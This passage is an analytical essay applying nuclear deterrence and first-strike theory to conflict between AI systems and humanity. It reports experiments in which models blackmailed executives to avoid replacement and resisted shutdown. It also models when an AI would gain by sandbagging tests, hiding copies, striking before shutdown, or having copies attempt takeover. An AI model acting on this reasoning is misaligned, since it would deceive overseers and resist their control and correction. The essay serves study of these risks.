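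His concern has some outside support. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and national security experts a scenario about a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. A better test of first-strike reasoning would give models the same crisis with and without a deadline, and vary the strength of the evidence that an attack was coming. It would also include a version in which the opponent couldn't attack, as Simunovic's experiment did.

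### Models threatened with replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested threats to the model itself, rather than to imaginary countries like those Payne's models defended. Researchers placed 16 models from several companies in fictional firms, where the models handled email and could act without approval. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The model's assigned goal also conflicted with the firm's new direction. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

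This combines two motives, so the researchers also tested them separately. Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement but had no conflict with the firm's goals. That is the closest these experiments come to an AI acting only to avoid being switched off. In a different scenario, some models leaked confidential documents when their goals conflicted with the firm's but they faced no threat of replacement. This suggests that removing the threat of shutdown would not be enough to make such a model safe.

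Blackmail is not a disarming strike, because the executive can still report the model and have it shut down. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was contrived. It left the model few ways to protect its position and presented it directly with the damaging information, much as Payne's prompt presented his models with a first strike. The company said it had not seen this behaviour in real use. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so the rates should not be applied to current systems.

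In one variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This is a reason not to be reassured by good behaviour in an obvious test. But the researchers did not control what the model believed, and whatever made it treat a run as real may also have made it more likely to blackmail the executive.

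Shutdown experiments test more directly whether a model will let people switch it off. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still prevented it in 7 of 100.

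Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the models were confused about their instructions. The models had been told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would make finishing impossible. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added that the shutdown instruction took priority, the resistance disappeared. This is a strong objection to reading the original result as self-preservation, because a model acting to preserve itself would have had no reason to stop resisting.

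Palisade then tested more models with clearer instructions, and some still interfered, in one case up to 97% of the time. Confusion about priorities therefore does not explain every case, but it is still hard to say what does. The rates depended heavily on the wording, including how much it suggested that the model's survival was at stake. A model might resist because it wants to continue existing, because it has learned to finish tasks almost regardless of the consequences, or because the prompt resembles stories in which machines resist. In a single run, the result for the overseers is the same whatever the reason, but the reason matters when they choose a remedy. Clearer instructions can help a model that is too focused on its task but would do little to reassure one that feared for its survival.

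### Motives in the 2026 break-ins

The 2026 incidents are more serious evidence in one respect, because the damage was real. METR investigated the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber test, and judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during cyber tests, where hacking was their assigned task. Neither explanation involves a model attacking because it expected to be shut down.

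The model that Anthropic deliberately trained on flawed tasks also seemed to seek higher scores when it attacked other systems in simulations. All three cases look more like what RAND calls opportunistic aggression than preemption or prevention, because nobody had to threaten the agents first. Promising not to delete a model would probably not have prevented any of these attacks, but better isolation might have.

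A threat of shutdown might still have made a difference. Nobody varied the threat in these incidents, and the agents may never have considered it. Their messages and recorded reasoning may also leave out part of what drove their behaviour. To identify fear of shutdown as a motive, researchers would need to run the same agents on the same task, changing only whether they expected to be switched off. If attacks were common with that expectation and rare without it, the result would resemble Simunovic's, in which almost half of the players attacked when under threat, compared with 1 in 26 when not.

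## Which assumptions of nuclear theory fail for an AI facing humanity?

Cold War strategists assumed that the two governments could study each other only from the outside, but researchers can run controlled experiments on an AI. Several of the strategists' other assumptions fit an AI just as badly.

| Assumption in nuclear theory | An AI facing humanity | Effect on a first strike |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides can retaliate | An AI can't after a complete shutdown | More likely |
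| Both have people and land to lose | Only humanity does | More likely by the AI |
| Governments can count weapons | Abilities are hard to measure and easy to hide | Could go either way |
| Both decide at similar speed | The AI is much faster | More likely |
| Power changes slowly | One upgrade can change it | More likely, unless people slow down |
| Neither can inspect or alter the other's mind | Overseers can do some of both | Less likely if the AI suspects a test, more likely if it fears retraining |
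| Striking is costly and irreversible | A pause can be cheap and temporary | More likely by overseers, less likely by an AI that expects a restart |
| Both want to survive | An AI may not care | Depends on its goals |
| Each side is one decision-maker | Many copies face many institutions | Could go either way |

### Retaliation and things to lose

A nuclear power that strikes first has to expect retaliation, because some of the victim's weapons will probably survive. An AI that runs in one data centre can't retaliate once its overseers cut the power, so they risk little by shutting it down, and the AI has a reason to act before they do. Hidden copies on other servers would work like missile submarines. They would let the AI wait out a crisis, but would also let it threaten people with less fear of the consequences.

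People can retaliate after most attacks by an AI that leads in only one domain. Their threat may lose force as the AI improves, however. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a bargain with an AI that doesn't care about people. It leaves them resources only because it needs what they supply or because they could damage it. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people, γ the damage people could do as a fraction of that output, and x the share of resources people need to be as well off as before AI. They can stay that well off only if:

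x < (1 − θ) + γ

Suppose people need 10% of resources, the AI could produce 95% of its full output alone, and people could destroy 20% of that output (γ). The right side is 5% + 20% = 25%, which is more than 10%, so the condition holds. If the AI becomes ten times as productive and people can do only the same absolute damage, γ falls to 2% and the right side to 7%, so the condition fails. An AI ahead in only one field still depends on people for much more than 5% of its output, so this danger is further away.

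War doesn't necessarily follow if the condition fails, since people might accept a peaceful bargain that leaves them poorer. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that even an AI too strong to punish need not steal everything. People who expect theft will produce little worth stealing, so the AI might gain more by supplying them on credit and collecting the debt.

An AI also has no cities to protect. It needs the same data centres to fight and to survive, so the distinction between attacking an enemy's weapons (counterforce) and attacking what it values (countervalue) disappears. Overseers who destroy the hardware to disarm the AI have nothing left to threaten. This makes the AI harder to deter, though Mohseni accepts that an AI able to get what it wants without taking anything from people could leave them alone.

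### Counting, speed and growth

An AI's abilities are harder to measure than a missile arsenal, and the AI may hide them on purpose. In Mohseni's model, people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, but such AIs are rare enough that people let an ordinary-looking one continue. A capable AI therefore gains by underperforming in tests if the loss from underperforming is smaller than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. If continuing is worth 50 and the tests catch 60% of AIs that underperform on purpose, the AI gains by hiding its abilities whenever the loss is below 20.

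A peaceful AI that wants to continue would have the same reason to hide its abilities, so hiding them is not evidence of hostile intent. Overseers who treated it as evidence might attack an AI that was only afraid of them. Overseers can also benefit from secrecy, because an AI that doesn't know how many safeguards people have can't be sure of disabling them all. In the rocket experiment by Abbink and colleagues, players who couldn't see each other's weapons rarely attacked.

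Leaders in a nuclear crisis might have had only minutes to decide, but both sides had the same human limits. Goldstein suggests that AIs may decide within nanoseconds. This is an exaggeration for language models, which need seconds or longer to work through a plan, but they are still much faster than a committee. People can keep up only by using automatic systems to pause an AI. This resembles launch on warning, except that a false alarm would do far less harm.

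A single upgrade can also shift power suddenly, but people can refuse to make it. Suppose the present arrangement gives people 60 and the AI 40, while a stronger AI would raise the total to 200 but leave people only 50. In Mohseni's model, people halt development, although 200 is enough to make both sides better off. The AI could change their minds by promising them 80, but only if something would hold it to the promise once it was stronger. Mohseni therefore recommends building such commitments while people can still halt development.

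### Overseers can test and rewrite the AI

A Cold War leader might doubt a radar warning, but he had no reason to suspect that his enemy had staged the whole world around him. An AI does have reason to suspect this. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on identity in AI systems, points out that an AI usually can't sense where it is running, which makes it easy to place in a simulation.

Suppose an AI sees an opportunity to attack that would have a 60% chance of success if real, but thinks nine out of ten such opportunities are tests. Its chance of winning is then 6%, and it would probably expose itself in a test. Frequent, realistic tests can therefore deter an AI even if people could not retaliate after a real attack, though they would do little if the AI could recognise them.

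Overseers can also repeat a negotiation. If an AI refuses a request, a user can often roll the conversation back and try again, knowing what went wrong, while the AI remembers nothing. A company could do this with thousands of copies to find the smallest concession the model would accept. *The Artificial Self* suggests that an AI in this position should follow fixed policies and reveal little in each exchange. That is sensible for the AI, but it would make a peaceful model harder to distinguish from one that is hiding something.

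Retraining has no equivalent in nuclear strategy. Overseers can change an AI's goals without damaging any computers, and for the AI's old goals this is as bad as defeat. Being open to inspection could also help the AI, because people might one day be able to check its intentions directly, which has never been possible with a government. Current methods identify some of the concepts a model is using, but this falls well short of proving its intentions, and the AI would still be unable to check its overseers' intentions in the same way.

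Overseers could earn some trust by giving up the power to deceive the AI or roll it back, at least during negotiations. But they use simulations to look for dangerous behaviour, so giving up more of that power would leave them knowing less about the AI.

### A shutdown that people can undo

Overseers are more willing to act on weak evidence when they can take reversible steps, such as cutting an AI's internet access, removing some of its tools or pausing it for a week. Whether this leads the AI to strike first depends on what it expects to happen after such a step.

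The AI in the earlier extension of Saklakov's model earns 1 per step, has a discount factor of 0.99, and has a 50% chance of winning if it strikes. Running undisturbed is worth 100 to it, and striking is worth 49.5. If the threat is immediate, permanent shutdown, it should strike when it thinks the chance of shutdown is above about 50%. If the threat is only a 20-step pause, accepting the pause is worth about 82, so it should not strike even if the pause is certain.

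In this example, the AI has to believe there is more than about a 60% chance that people will restart it. It also has to expect to keep its goals, since a restarted model with new goals would not advance the old ones. *Model weight preservation* argues that a promise only to store its weights would do little to reassure it.

Frequent pauses could still provoke an AI. If it repeatedly ran for 20 steps and then stood idle for 30, continuing that way would be worth only about 46 to it, less than striking. A pause is therefore safest when it is short and rare, and when the AI has good reason to expect a restart.

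### Copies and the wish to survive

Deterrence theorists could usually assume that a government wanted to survive. It is less clear what survival would mean for an AI. *The Pando Problem* distinguishes the AI in one conversation from the model behind all conversations. An AI might identify with either of these, with a persona, or with a whole series of successive models. An AI that identifies with its weights has a reason to resist their deletion, while one that identifies with the series may see its replacement by a newer model as normal.

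*The Artificial Self* reports that telling a model to adopt a different identity can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. Doing so might therefore be a simple way to reduce a model's fear of replacement, though it may not work on future systems whose identities are harder to change.

Moore and Gottlieb's *Never forget where you came from* summarises the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that a person can have as much reason to care about a copy of himself as about his own future. An AI that reasoned this way would lose little if one of its copies stopped.

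An AI that doesn't value its own continuation has no reason to attack in self-defence, but its overseers can't deter it by threatening to switch it off. If its copies share a goal, each copy may be expendable. Suppose 100 copies each plan one takeover attempt, with an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% if overseers shut down only the copies they catch, but 1% if the copies try one at a time and overseers shut them all down after the first failure.

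A promise to spare peaceful AIs can reduce mutual fear between people and AIs with different goals, but it would be dangerous if it covered copies of the attacker. Copying also helps the overseers, though. They can study one copy in isolation to learn about the rest, and a safeguard that stops one copy will often stop the others.

Copies of an AI can come to differ because developers modify them. Mohseni considers variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose an aligned variant leaves people 10% of its resources and a misaligned one leaves nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 30% of the resources of those they catch, misaligned variants lose 15% on average, more than aligned ones give up, and die out. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. Once misaligned variants make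 up more than a third of the population, they take over. A peace agreement with today's AIs might then have little effect on the AIs that replace them.

### Humanity has no president

Nuclear theorists usually treated a state as one player, with a leader who could order an attack or call it off. Nobody has that authority over humanity. People are therefore harder to disarm, because an AI would have to defeat many independent institutions, but they would also find it harder to shut the AI down completely. If an AI runs at 20 sites under different operators, and each operator independently has a 95% chance of complying with a request to switch it off, the chance that all 20 comply is only about 36%.

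Some people might also side with the AI. Rendall and colleagues cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. Like hidden copies, such an ally would give the AI less reason to hurry, but its overseers would have more reason to act quickly, since they would need to stop the AI before it found an ally.

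Divisions among people also weaken their bargaining position. In Mohseni's model, if several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A company or coalition that controls something irreplaceable, such as the most advanced chips, keeps its leverage, but the rest of humanity benefits only if that group chooses to protect them.

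*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) offers some evidence that extra players make peace harder. Language models played games in which each side gained from mutual restraint but could strike first. Adding players raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points, and the models reasoned more about vulnerability and preemption. Communication reduced mutual first strikes. All the players were language models, so the result is only a weak guide to how human institutions would behave.

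### Borders, civilians and other focal points

Enemies sometimes limit a war without negotiating. In the Korean War, China and the United States fought in Korea but did not try to conquer each other's territory. Schelling explained such restraint by focal points, options that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them. For example, people who are offered a prize if they all name the same positive number without communicating tend to choose the number 1. In war, a coast, a border or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons can be a focal point.

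Goldstein argues that people and AIs would lack many of these focal points. He describes the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other side fights a limited war | Other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited war** | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0 / 0.3 |
| **Total war** | 0.3 / 0 | 0.1 / 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both hold back. But with these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. A focal point can give it that confidence.

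Goldstein, following Schelling, thinks a limit often has to apply to both sides. A country may spare enemy cities because it wants the enemy to spare its own. An AI may have no civilians to protect in return, and any AI might be able to fight. It may also have no territory, and its data centres may stand inside human cities, so people could not bomb them without killing other people. People treat nuclear and biological weapons as separate categories, but an AI, being software, might not.

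His argument explains how a war might escalate, but its effect on the decision to start one is less clear. If peace were worth 0.45 to each side, each would lose 0.05 by fighting a limited war instead, and 0.35 by fighting a total one. Two sides that expected any war to become total would therefore have more reason to keep the peace. If one of them attacked anyway, it would have no reason to hold back, so its first strike would probably be as large as it could manage.

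AIs may also already share many human focal points, since language models learn from human writing. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players had to choose the same answer from a list without communicating. The models often agreed with one another at least as often as people did, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions when they were trying to coordinate. Longer reasoning did not help the models, and one often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list.

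When told to pick the answer most culturally relevant to people, the models agreed with one another more often, matching or exceeding the human level. But this score measures agreement among models, which could all settle on an answer that few people would choose. In Nottingham, for example, the models favoured central options, while people relied on a wider range of cues. The experiment is evidence that models and people share at least some focal points, but choosing from a list is much easier than finding a limit in a war.

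Knowing that people consider hospitals off limits doesn't give an AI a reason to respect that limit, and it may have nothing comparable of its own to protect. People, in turn, may not extend all their norms to AIs. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players' first offers averaged about 3 points to opponents labelled human and 2.5 to those labelled AI, though there was no clear difference in what players kept in the final agreements.

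People and AIs could also create limits deliberately. They can talk before a conflict, unlike enemies who have to guess each other's limits. They could agree, for example, that people won't delete an AI's weights as long as it doesn't physically harm anyone. Goldstein revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of published "price lists", which might match each human city with a cluster of computers. Such a list would restrain an AI only if it cared about the computers.

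Goldstein also suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war could stop at its border. This might make a war easier to limit and less destructive, but it would also give a misaligned AI a base that its overseers could not easily shut down.

### The part of the theory that needs no missiles

Much of first-strike theory never depended on nuclear weapons. Schelling began with the example of a burglar and a householder, and Fearon used two gunslingers. Saklakov's game of trust between people and an AI consists only of choices and payoffs. Totschnig (2023) argues in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* that mutual vulnerability between an AI and humanity could by itself lead to all-out war, and that attempts to control the AI might help cause it. Goldstein likewise thinks the structure of the game matters more than whether the opponent is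 one superintelligence or many weaker agents.

The logic of preemption carries over to AI. If each side gains enough by moving first and neither can trust the other to wait, both have a reason to attack, whether they are human or AI. But the logic alone doesn't determine how much each side would gain. In the example of the 20-step pause, the same AI fights or accepts being switched off depending only on whether it expects a restart.

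Game theorists also usually take the players and their goals as given. An AI that copies itself can change the number of players, and overseers who train an AI help decide what it will want. Schelling could advise a government on how to make an attack less rewarding for its rival, but not on how to change the rival's goals.
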